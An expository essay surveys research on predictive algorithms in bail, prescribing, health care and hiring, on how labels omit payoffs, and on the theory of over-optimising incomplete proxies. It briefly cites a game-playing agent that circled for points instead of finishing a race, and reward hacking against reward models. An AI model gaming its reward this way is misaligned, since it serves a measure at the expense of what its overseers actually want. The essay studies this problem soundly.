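This pattern limits which aims could justify the judges' decisions. A judge who wanted to punish people with long criminal records, an aim the test assumes she doesn't have, would jail more of the high-risk group, which is the opposite of the error Rambachan found. Sympathy for homeless defendants could produce that error, since people without an address may miss a letter from the court. The test cannot rule out such sympathy, but the sympathy would have to be strong enough to account for the whole gap.

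The bail study pooled the judges' decisions and compared them with a single algorithm. Rambachan argues that drawing conclusions from this comparison about how judges decide requires assuming that all judges share the same payoffs, that those payoffs don't vary with the defendant's characteristics, and that no judge has better private information than another. His own test examines one judge at a time and needs none of these assumptions. But it is narrower, because a judge can pass it and still get worse results than the algorithm on everything the court wants.

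He also simulated replacing judges with an algorithm. He scored each rule on two errors, releasing people who miss court and jailing people who would have attended, and assumed the worst about the missing outcomes. For judges who had failed the test, an algorithm that decided only the safest and riskiest cases did at least as well as the judge however the two errors were weighted, and up to 20 per cent better. Replacing these judges in every case brought no improvement or made things worse when an unnecessary detention was given between 0.3 and 0.8 times the weight of a missed court date, and for some weights the results were 25 per cent worse. Rambachan suggests that in the middle of the risk scale these judges may have had useful private information and aims close enough to the policymaker's.

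Rambachan notes that the score in this simulation leaves out fairness between groups. It also leaves out effects on jobs and families. The finding that partial replacement never does worse therefore holds for the two factors the score includes, but might not hold for a court with wider concerns. New York also changed its bail law substantially in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig caution that it is not yet clear how far results from 2008 to 2013 apply to the new system.

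### Judges who overrule a risk score

The New York algorithm was used only in a simulation. Many American judges now receive a real risk score and may overrule it, perhaps because they have better information, different aims, or both. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, along with a recommendation.

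They compared the rate of misconduct among each judge's defendants, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, with the rate expected if the algorithm had released the same number of people. A judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers do, but agrees with its ranking of defendants, will get the same result as the algorithm. If her result differs, she must have ranked defendants differently. As in the four-type example, though, equal release rates don't remove the effect of an extra value that varies from person to person.

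The comparison requires an estimate of how defendants would have behaved on release when the judge jailed them but the algorithm would not have. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from the outcomes of similar defendants who, by chance, came before more lenient judges, extending the trend across judges to cover everyone below a given risk score. This requires stronger assumptions than putting bounds on the missing outcomes. But simple best- and worst-case bounds that ignored the assignment of judges would have been almost useless here, since they put the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm anywhere between 0 and 98 per cent.

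On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 per cent of all judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. Their release rates covered about the same range as their colleagues' and they had similar years of experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

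Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges were pursuing different aims by repeating the analysis counting only missed court dates, then only new arrests, then only new violent crime, and finally weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The results were similar each time, and also within groups defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. A general preference for, say, releasing younger defendants is therefore unlikely to explain them.

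Unrecorded sympathy could still lower a judge's score if it varied within those groups. Angelova and colleagues accept that such a judge may not be bad at predicting misconduct, but they maintain that she would still fall short of her legal mandate, because the law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct and explicitly forbids them to pursue other objectives. The argument would be much weaker for sentencing or college admissions.

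Some of the less successful judges' behaviour is also hard to explain by any consistent aim. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants, but misconduct among the people they released did not detectably change. How much a judge values liberty should not depend on which case she heard beforehand, so this looks like a mistake.

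Angelova and colleagues also trained a second algorithm to predict each judge's decisions from the information available to the original algorithm. The successful judges did better than the predicted versions of their own decisions, which suggests that they were using helpful information that the algorithm lacked, while the other judges did worse. In a survey about setting cash bail, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

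The 90 per cent here and the 20 per cent in New York count different things. Angelova and colleagues take the legal objective as given and count the judges who serve it less well than the algorithm. Rambachan counts only judges whose decisions would remain unjustifiable under a wide range of aims and private information. Many judges could pass his test and fail theirs. Counting them would help show how much a verdict on a judge depends on whose aims the researcher adopts, but neither study provides that count, because the cities, years and tools were different.

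### Doctors who prescribe before the test result

General practitioners face a similar problem when a patient may have a urinary tract infection. An antibiotic helps only if the cause is bacterial, and a laboratory culture to confirm this takes days. Prescribing at once spares some patients several days of illness, but unnecessary use helps bacteria develop resistance, which harms future patients. A doctor who prescribes often may be bad at recognising bacterial infections, or may care more about her current patient than about resistance.

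Ribers and Ullrich (2019), in *Battling Antibiotic Resistance*, linked Danish administrative records to laboratory results and trained a model to predict which infections were bacterial. They simulated a policy that gave some patients antibiotics immediately and made others wait for the test result. The policy reduced antibiotic use by 7.4 per cent while treating as many bacterial infections as before. The bail study makes the same kind of comparison, in which the algorithm improves one outcome while another stays fixed.

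The prescribing data avoid the bail study's main difficulty, because the laboratory reports if bacteria were present whether or not the doctor prescribed. Some selection remains, because results exist only for patients whose doctor sent a sample to the laboratory, and these patients may differ from those who were never tested.

In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020), Ribers and Ullrich tried to separate doctors' aims from their ability to diagnose. Their model lets doctors differ both in how accurately they recognise a bacterial infection and in how much weight they give to antibiotic resistance. Among patients with the same predicted risk of bacterial infection, a skilled doctor will prescribe more often to those whose tests later come back positive, because she has noticed something that the records don't contain. A doctor who cares little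 about resistance will prescribe more often to everybody in the group, including those whose tests come back negative.

Ribers and Ullrich found large differences between doctors in both respects. In their simulations, combining the algorithm's predictions with the doctors' own diagnostic skill reduced prescribing by 25.4 per cent. They evaluated the policies using the doctors' estimated weights on resistance and then those of a more cautious social planner. The combination did better than the alternatives under both sets of weights, so choosing between the policies did not require deciding how much resistance should count. In a later paper, *Complementarities between Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, they found that letting the algorithm make every prescribing decision did not improve on the doctors' decisions. Leaving some decisions to doctors who had useful diagnostic information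 reduced overprescribing by 20.3 per cent.

This method also needs an assumption about which of a patient's circumstances may change the payoff. A doctor may reasonably prescribe at a lower probability of infection for a frail patient, for whom a few days' delay could be dangerous. If a model uses a single weight for all her patients, her extra prescriptions to frail patients who test negative will look like poor diagnosis. Recording frailty and letting the weight vary with it would correct the error, but the researcher must first suspect that frailty matters.

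## How labels and training data leave payoffs out

In the bail and prescribing studies, researchers tried to infer what people wanted from decisions those people had already made. A developer building a new system starts instead with what the adopter wants and has to turn it into a quantity that a model can predict. A payoff can be left out at any stage of this process.

Suppose a hospital can offer extra nursing and extra appointments to a few hundred patients, and wants to choose those whose health would improve most. Nobody records that improvement, because it is the difference between a patient's health with the programme and without it, and each patient experiences only one. The hospital has bills, diagnoses and blood tests, but only for people who came in. If a man puts up with chest pain for a year because he can't take time off work, the hospital has no record of it.

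The developer then chooses one recorded quantity as the label. If she chooses next year's bills, a patient's pain counts only to the extent that somebody charges for treating it. The model will use anything that helps predict bills, including facts that affect spending but not illness, such as how close a patient lives to a specialist clinic. Finally, the hospital enrols everyone above a cut-off, assuming that the patients with the highest scores would gain the most. This assumption can be wrong even when the label is right. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give the example of a student who is likely to drop out of school because he plans to move to another city. A programme to prevent dropping out would help him much less than it would help a failing student.

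### A care score that predicted cost

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for such programmes. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a leading one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, along with the patients' later medical records. Outside researchers rarely get this much access to a commercial product.

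The data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward for enrolment anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at clinical measurements. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, and more severe anaemia and kidney failure.

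The cause was the label, which was each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The algorithm predicted these costs about equally accurately for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate forecast of cost would underrate their need. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more of their spending went on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to mistrust and discrimination in the consulting room.

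Routine checks could easily have missed the problem. A developer who compared the score with the label it was trained to predict would have found little difference between the groups. Someone who looked only at proportions might even have thought the score favoured Black patients, because they made up about 12 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic cut-off.

To estimate how many places were at stake, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real score could not be expected to achieve this, because the simulation uses patients' actual health, which a model would have to predict.

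In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, each with a different label, and compared the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent. "Avoidable costs" here means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
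|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting the measure it was trained on, but none does badly on the others. The Black share of the top group, though, nearly doubles from the first row to the last. A developer who compared the three labels only on predictive performance could think the choice between them was minor.

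There was some reason to use cost as the label, since one purpose of these programmes is to save money, but it omits another of the hospital's payoffs, the health that patients gain regardless of cost. Even a hospital that cared only about money might do better with a different label. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programmes mainly prevent the crises that lead to expensive emergency care, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. The programmes may therefore save little on a patient whose high costs come from a planned course of treatment.

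The hospital's doctors made the enrolment decision for most patients, so they could in principle have accounted for the missing payoff, but they did so only slightly. Among patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of the score would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

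After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They kept the same predictors and training process, so most of the measured gap came from what the model was trained to predict. At the time of the article, they were still working on a version for wider use.

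### Arrest as a record of offending

The health system's files recorded cost accurately, but cost was the wrong target. A criminal record has a different fault, because it depends on what the police did as well as what the offender did. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites research from Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. Another study it cites used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that some neighbourhoods got more tickets than others for the same amount of speeding.

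Earlier decisions can distort medical records too. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm for predicting hospital readmission that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. Patients with asthma were more likely to go to intensive care, where better treatment reduced their chance of readmission. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

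If a label is biased, adding a predictor can improve a model's forecast of the label while making its forecast of the true outcome worse. Developers often respond to doubts about a model by giving it more data, usually because they expect a useful predictor to improve the forecast and the model to ignore a useless one. This reasoning is sound if the label is the true outcome or differs from it only by random error.

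Suppose that in each of two districts, half the people are frequent offenders, with an 80 per cent chance of committing a crime in any year, and half are occasional offenders, with a 20 per cent chance. One district is heavily policed, and police there arrest half of those who offend, compared with a tenth in the other. The risks for next year then depend on the district and last year's arrest record.

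| District | Arrested last year | Chance of offending | Chance of arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | yes | 68% | 34% |
| Heavily policed | no | 44% | 22% |
| Lightly policed | yes | 68% | 7% |
| Lightly policed | no | 49% | 5% |

A model that predicts arrest from both facts will rate a person with a clean record in the heavily policed district as three times as risky as a person with an arrest in the other district, although the second person is much more likely to offend. A model that uses only the arrest record predicts arrests less accurately, but it never ranks a less likely offender above a more likely one. The model that uses both facts also rates people with clean records as riskier in the heavily policed district than in the other, although those people are less likely to offend (44 per cent against 49). A clean record is stronger evidence there because the police would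 have had a better chance of catching a frequent offender.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* proves a general version of this. Take two models trained on the same biased label, one of which uses an extra predictor. Among people who are otherwise alike, the extra predictor raises the forecast for some and lowers it for others. Let D be the variance of those shifts, and let C be the covariance between the fuller model's forecast and the true outcome among otherwise similar people. Adding the predictor changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

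D − 2C

The predictor therefore helps only if C is more than half of D. When the label is the true outcome, C equals D and an extra predictor never makes the forecast worse. When C is zero or negative, any predictor that changes the forecast makes it worse. In the example, C is negative because the district shifts the forecast in the wrong direction.

A developer can calculate D from her data, but C depends on the true outcome, which she usually can't see. To illustrate this, the researchers used the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. They predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, with and without an indicator for heavily policed areas. Since nobody knew who had really reoffended, they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the indicator worked better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend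 than others of the same age and record, while including it worked better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The developer can't tell from the arrest records which assumption is true, so she needs a theory of how the records were produced before she can decide what to put into the model.

Health care allows a more direct test, because patient records contain evidence of need as well as cost. For the care-management problem, the researchers used a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used all 150 predictors, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics such as race, sex and age. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases,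 and more Black patients. The hospital could therefore have recovered part of the missing payoff without changing the label, by leaving out predictors that mainly reflected spending.

### Labels that answer a different question

A label can also go wrong when people create it specifically to train a system. To build a system that detects violations of a rule, a developer might pay people to record whether certain features are present, then have a program apply the rule. If a school bans meals with a high sugar content, for example, the workers mark the sugary meals and the program counts each one as a violation. *Judging facts, judging norms* tested whether this procedure gives the same answer as asking people directly whether a meal breaks the rule.

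The researchers wrote four simple codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. Workers recruited online judged 2,000 images or pieces of text for each code, with 20 people per item in each version of the task. In the descriptive version, workers said whether each feature was present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if any feature was present. In the normative version, workers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons.

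The labels from people who only described the items contained more violations. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Answers about individual items differed significantly between the two versions for 37.8 per cent of the meals but only 3.5 per cent of the comments. Among meals the descriptive workers had disagreed about, the figure was about 63 per cent.

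The researchers also tested whether a lack of context explained this difference, since "high skin exposure" could mean different things in an office and at a party. In a third version, workers described the features knowing the setting, and their answers still differed from the normative judgements. People seem to apply a stricter standard before they will say that somebody has broken a rule, even when the rule consists entirely of features they can see.

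Here the omitted payoff is whatever makes people reluctant to condemn a borderline case. A landlord who bans large dogs may not want to evict a tenant whose spaniel is slightly too big. Models trained on the descriptive labels reproduced the difference, and found more violations than human judges did under all four codes. This reduced performance at least as much as the problems developers usually worry about, such as noisy labels or too little data.

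The codes were fictional and the workers had no stake in the outcome, so the size of the gap could be quite different in a court or on a real platform. But the researchers identify real systems that appear to have used factual labels this way, including tools for detecting toxic comments, breaches of a construction site's dress code and cheating in online exams. Labelling the features more carefully would not solve the problem, because the workers may be correctly answering a different question from the one the school wants answered.

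### Training on past human choices

Developers can avoid collecting new judgements by training a model on decisions an organisation has already made. The model may copy the decision makers' prejudices, but Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019) shows that it need not if their decisions were inconsistent enough.

In his model, a recruiter can interview one of two candidates. A Type 1 candidate passes the interview with probability p₁, and a Type 0 candidate with a lower probability p₀. The recruiter earns a reward r if the candidate passes, but he is prejudiced, and choosing Type 0 gives him an extra private benefit b. His judgement also varies for irrelevant reasons, such as the weather or a football result, which add a random amount η to the appeal of Type 1. He therefore chooses Type 1 when

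r·p₁ + η > r·p₀ + b

The probability of this is q, which we assume is at most a half. An engineer then receives the records. The label is 1 for candidates who got a job offer and 0 for those who failed the interview or never had one. The label averages q·p₁ for Type 1 and (1 − q)·p₀ for Type 0, and the algorithm always chooses the type with the higher average.

Suppose Type 1 candidates pass 60 per cent of interviews and Type 0 candidates pass 30 per cent. If the recruiter chooses Type 1 on 40 per cent of occasions, the averages are 0.24 for Type 1 (0.4 × 0.6) and 0.18 for Type 0 (0.6 × 0.3). The algorithm always chooses the type with the higher average, here Type 1, so the pass rate rises from 42 to 60 per cent. If the recruiter chooses Type 1 only 20 per cent of the time, the averages are 0.12 and 0.24. The algorithm then always chooses Type 0, and the pass rate falls from 36 to 30 per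 cent because good candidates are no longer occasionally chosen by accident.

The switch happens when q equals p₀/(p₀ + p₁), which is one third in this example. If Type 0 candidates passed only 10 per cent of interviews, it would be one seventh, so a larger mistake takes less noise to correct. The model also implies that very consistent experts can be poor sources of training data, because they rarely try the candidates they underrate. The usual tests of accuracy can also mislead, because an algorithm that copies a perfectly consistent recruiter will fit the historical records better than one that corrects an erratic recruiter.

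Cowgill's algorithm can avoid the recruiter's bias because its label also reflects the interview, which the recruiter doesn't control. If the engineer had trained the algorithm to predict the recruiter's choices instead, it would have learned that he prefers Type 0 and would always have chosen Type 0, however erratic he was. Wang and colleagues' claim that training on biased human judgements produces a biased model applies to this second case, so it doesn't contradict Cowgill's result.

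The escape also depends on the interview measuring the right thing. Cowgill finds that if interviewers undervalue Type 1's successes enough, no amount of noise in selection will help. In the example, if the interviewers gave Type 1 less than half the credit it deserved, the algorithm would choose Type 0 even if the recruiter had been picking at random. An omitted payoff causes the same difficulty. Random choices reveal how unfamiliar candidates perform in interviews, but if the interview doesn't test whether candidates will help their colleagues, the algorithm won't learn that, however many are interviewed.

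*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on four years of applications, each labelled by whether the applicant got an offer, and used it to score about 40,000 new ones. The model gave about 800 applicants at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. The company chose half of these at random for an automatic interview and left the other half to its usual screeners. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

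The screeners would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway. The useful evidence comes from a further 30 per cent, whom the algorithm approved but the screeners would have rejected. Of these, 37 per cent passed their interviews. Cowgill reports that they were 14 per cent more likely to pass than candidates whom both approved, and 18 per cent more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. Lines of code can be a poor measure of a programmer's work, but the company did not reward people for them, partly to avoid encouraging inefficient code, and colleagues reviewed each contribution.

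The algorithm might have improved these measures by selecting candidates who were worse in other ways the company cared about. Cowgill could check some of these because the company had begun asking interviewers to rate candidates on other qualities. Candidates picked by the algorithm scored about the same on general aptitude and higher on leadership and cultural fit. The algorithm also selected more women, racial minorities, and people without referrals or elite college degrees.

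Cowgill attributes the gains to noise, and says they were largest among candidates whom the screeners rarely chose but treated inconsistently. The March 2020 draft gives little support for this explanation, because its section on the role of noise is blank. Some comparisons of interview results also contain placeholders instead of numbers. The experiment is better evidence that this algorithm chose well than that noise was the reason, and it covers one job at one location.

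An employer looking for an omitted payoff can't tell from an algorithm's weights alone which candidates will do better under it than under human screeners. An algorithm may count inexperience against candidates and still help inexperienced ones, if the screeners had counted it against them even more. The employer also can't assume that screeners will make up for what the label omits. When screeners knew that the algorithm had approved a candidate, they agreed with it in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent when they judged independently.

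### Bad method or bad construction?

Wang and colleagues think the gap between a label and an aim is close to unavoidable. They define "predictive optimization" systems as those that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. Bail algorithms and the care score fit this definition. Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight consequential ones in detail for seven recurring faults.

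One of these faults is a mismatch between what the model predicts (the target) and what the institution cares about (the construct). An employer who wants good workers may predict how much a salesperson will sell, whether a flight attendant will stay a year, or how clients will rate a tutor. But a salesperson can close many deals while being rude to customers, and students' ratings of teachers are known to be biased. Social scientists routinely use imperfect measures, but Wang and colleagues argue that the consequences are more serious when an institution uses one to make decisions about individuals. They say some mismatch will always remain, because institutions can rarely observe directly what they care about.

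They also reject the claim that many policy decisions resemble choosing whether to take an umbrella. They found no case among those they examined in which an institution could identify the best action from a forecast without also knowing the action's effects. They conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

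Ludwig and Mullainathan explained the problem differently in 2021. They agree that the data almost never represent everything decision makers want or know, but they blame "shoddy construction", meaning poor human choices about how to build and use algorithms. In their view, economists have long experience with incomplete data, and developers neglect these problems because regulation gives them little reason not to. They also argue that an algorithm's faults are easier to find and correct than a judge's.

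The care score gives some support to both views. Changing the label removed 84 per cent of the measured gap, as Ludwig and Mullainathan would expect, although Mullainathan also co-wrote the study of the score. But the repair was possible only because the files already contained diagnoses and test results. No comparable record exists of who commits crimes, so a developer trying to repair an arrest label has to rely on assumptions. Many hospitals used the care score, but the problem went unnoticed until researchers with unusual access looked for it. Predicting cost was normal in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it.

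Wang and colleagues are probably right that a perfect match is rare, but that alone does not justify rejecting these systems, because the people they would replace have faults too. The company's screeners, for example, were turning away applicants who would have passed its interviews. Wang and colleagues report at least partial evidence of every fault on their list in each of their eight cases, but this does not by itself show that people would be better off without the algorithms.

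Their argument about the burden of proof is stronger, especially where nobody can observe the true outcome. A hospital that doubts its score can compare it with blood tests, but a court has no similar check on its rearrest score, and defendants harmed by a mistake would struggle to prove it. For such systems, it is reasonable to ask the developer to explain how the records were produced and to show that the score still improves decisions under other plausible explanations of those records.

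## What happens when an incomplete objective is optimised harder

A care score that predicts cost merely ranks the patients a hospital already has. An agent with more freedom to act can push its measure much higher, and may do so by using up things the measure leaves out. The damage depends on whether the omitted things compete with the measured ones for time, money or attention, and on how far the agent pushes the measure.

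### Why objectives are incomplete

Even careful designers can leave things out of an objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday. She presumably doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, or to insist on delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, but the contract mentions neither. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers have recognised for decades that people can rarely write one. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, and drafting terms for the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Some terms would also be useless because no court could check whether the parties had kept to them.

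Developers face similar obstacles. They may not foresee a side effect, decide a rare case isn't worth the engineering, or want something no known training method can teach. People also leave some gaps on purpose. Two firms may plan to renegotiate a contract once they know more, and a developer may plan to revise the reward after seeing how the system behaves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

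The comparison is limited because a human agent has his own aims before he takes the job, so the principal must give him a reason to work. An AI agent starts with only the aims its developers give it. But if they train it on an incomplete reward, it may score well on that reward in ways that leave the adopter worse off, so a conflict of interest can still arise.

Human contracts also rely on law and custom to fill their gaps. If a contract for peas doesn't say they must be edible, a court can treat that as an implied term, but a reward function has no such backing. When OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, the agent went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. A current language model asked to buy peas would probably reject rotten ones, because it has learned from human writing what buyers expect. Further training on a reward that ignored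 freshness could still weaken that habit.

### Effort moves towards what counts

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed an agent with several tasks, only some of them easy to measure. Their core result, as Wang and Huang (2026) summarise it in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, is that the agent moves effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easily measured ones.

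Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between arithmetic and writing, and her school pays her a bonus based on arithmetic test results. Each hour she moves from writing to arithmetic raises her bonus, and her pay doesn't fall when her pupils' writing suffers. The bonus therefore discourages her from teaching writing, though the school never intended this. If she would have divided her time sensibly without a bonus, the school may be better off not paying one.

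This happens because the two subjects share the same ten hours, so more time on one leaves less for the other. Chalfin and colleagues feared that this kind of crowding out could happen when an algorithm selects workers.

### A model of over-optimisation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled an agent that pursues an incomplete proxy as far as it can. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the adopter's true utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

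The proxy increases with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L attributes. The agent changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy is as close as possible to its maximum. The agent can otherwise take any route.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its floor. Suppose one of them were still above its floor. The agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

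Now suppose the school replaces the teacher's judgement with a program that sets the timetable. Arithmetic gets s₁ hours and writing gets s₂, with s₁ + s₂ = 10. The school's true utility is ln(s₁) + ln(s₂), so each extra hour of a subject is worth less than the one before. The program maximises s₁ alone, starting from two hours of arithmetic and eight of writing.

| Hours of arithmetic (the proxy) | Hours of writing | True utility |
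|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Up to five hours of arithmetic, the proxy and the true utility rise together. Between five and eight hours, the true utility falls until the school has lost everything it gained. Past eight hours, the school is worse off than if it had left the timetable unchanged. Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall when training language models against reward models.

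The last steps reduce true utility the most. Going from 9 to 9.9 hours of arithmetic raises the proxy by 10% and lowers true utility by 2.21. Another 0.09 hours would lower it by 2.29 more. Someone watching only the proxy would see slow, steady progress throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with what they call sensitivity, the extra utility from an attribute divided by the extra resources it needs. Here it is 1/s₁ for arithmetic and 1/s₂ for writing. At the start, the sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.125, so moving time to arithmetic gains more than it loses. They are equal at five hours each. At nine hours of arithmetic, they are 0.11 and 1, so moving more time to arithmetic loses much more than it gains, because the school already has plenty of arithmetic.

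Their second theorem gives a condition for the loss to have no limit. For every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and give at least u, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Here that means the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or below, however low u is, as long as an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Otherwise, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this result.

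In the school, a true utility of at least 0 requires s₁ × s₂ to be at least 1, so neither subject can have less than about six minutes a week. Every other level of utility sets a similar minimum, so the condition holds. (To fit the theorem exactly, the attributes should be the logarithms of the hours, which can fall without limit.)

### Which conditions do the work

The harm from optimising an incomplete objective depends most on whether the measured and omitted goals compete for resources. If the two subjects had separate staff, with up to nine hours available for arithmetic and eight for writing, the program would raise arithmetic from two hours to nine and leave writing at eight. True utility would rise from 2.77 to 4.28. The proxy would still omit writing, but cutting writing would free no resources that arithmetic could use. The result could be even better if arithmetic lessons also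 improved pupils' writing. The bail study found a similar benefit. Its algorithm predicted only missed court dates, but it also reduced violent crime.

Spare resources delay the harm. If the school starts with two hours of arithmetic, five of writing and three unused, the program can add three hours of arithmetic before it has to cut any writing.

A minimum requirement can prevent the harm. If the law requires three hours of writing a week, the program will stop at (7, 3), where true utility is 3.04. This is higher than at the start, though lower than the school could achieve.

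The compactness condition rules out cases in which the attributes can replace each other at a constant rate. If the school's utility were s₁ + s₂, every way of dividing the ten hours would be worth 10, and the proxy could do no harm. If an hour of writing were always worth two of arithmetic, a program that maximised writing would also maximise true utility, but one that maximised arithmetic would lose utility with every hour it moved from writing. The theorem concerns all incomplete proxies at once, so a school can't conclude that its own proxy is safe just because the condition fails.

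Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content feed whose owner values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If the proxy is the sum of only the first two, fully optimising it raises them to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, which lowers utility to about 14.1. The example shows over-optimisation but not the unlimited loss of utility in the theorem. The model requires that lowering an attribute always frees resources, but here pushing diversity below zero would use them up.

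Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent optimises its measure as far as possible. A program that stopped at seven hours of arithmetic would leave the school better off whether or not there was a legal minimum for writing. The theorem does not predict whether, or how quickly, a real system will reach the harmful region.

### When a floor prevents the loss

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining these failures, partly because it leaves out the floors and is therefore too weak. In one of Neth's examples, compactness holds and the agent pursues a proxy to its limit, but true utility still rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25.

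Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes any utility with a lowest possible value. The school might think that a bad timetable can do only limited damage. Replacing U with 1/(1 + e^(−U)) would rank the timetables in the same order but keep utility above zero. Compactness would then fail, even though the program would choose the same timetable and the school would still regret it.

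Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every possible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in the starting state, and every possible state that puts this attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state.

Given the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that the proxy's best state is not the adopter's best state. Actual Balance implies that fully optimising the proxy leaves the adopter worse off than doing nothing. The example shows how one of these conditions can hold without the other as the floor on writing rises. Compactness holds in every row because it does not depend on floors.

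| Minimum hours of writing | Final timetable | True utility (2.77 at the start) | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (9.9, 0.1) | −0.01 | holds | holds |
| 1 | (9, 1) | 2.20 | holds | holds |
| 3 | (7, 3) | 3.04 | holds | fails |
| 6 | (4, 6) | 3.18 | fails | fails |

With a minimum of six hours, the incomplete proxy finds the best timetable allowed.

The Actual Balance condition comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the first theorem already establishes that writing will end up at its floor, and the condition adds that the school would be worse off there. It is still useful because a school can try to check it. The school can ask what would happen if writing fell to the lowest level that laws, budgets and parents would allow, rather than whether a set of states is compact.

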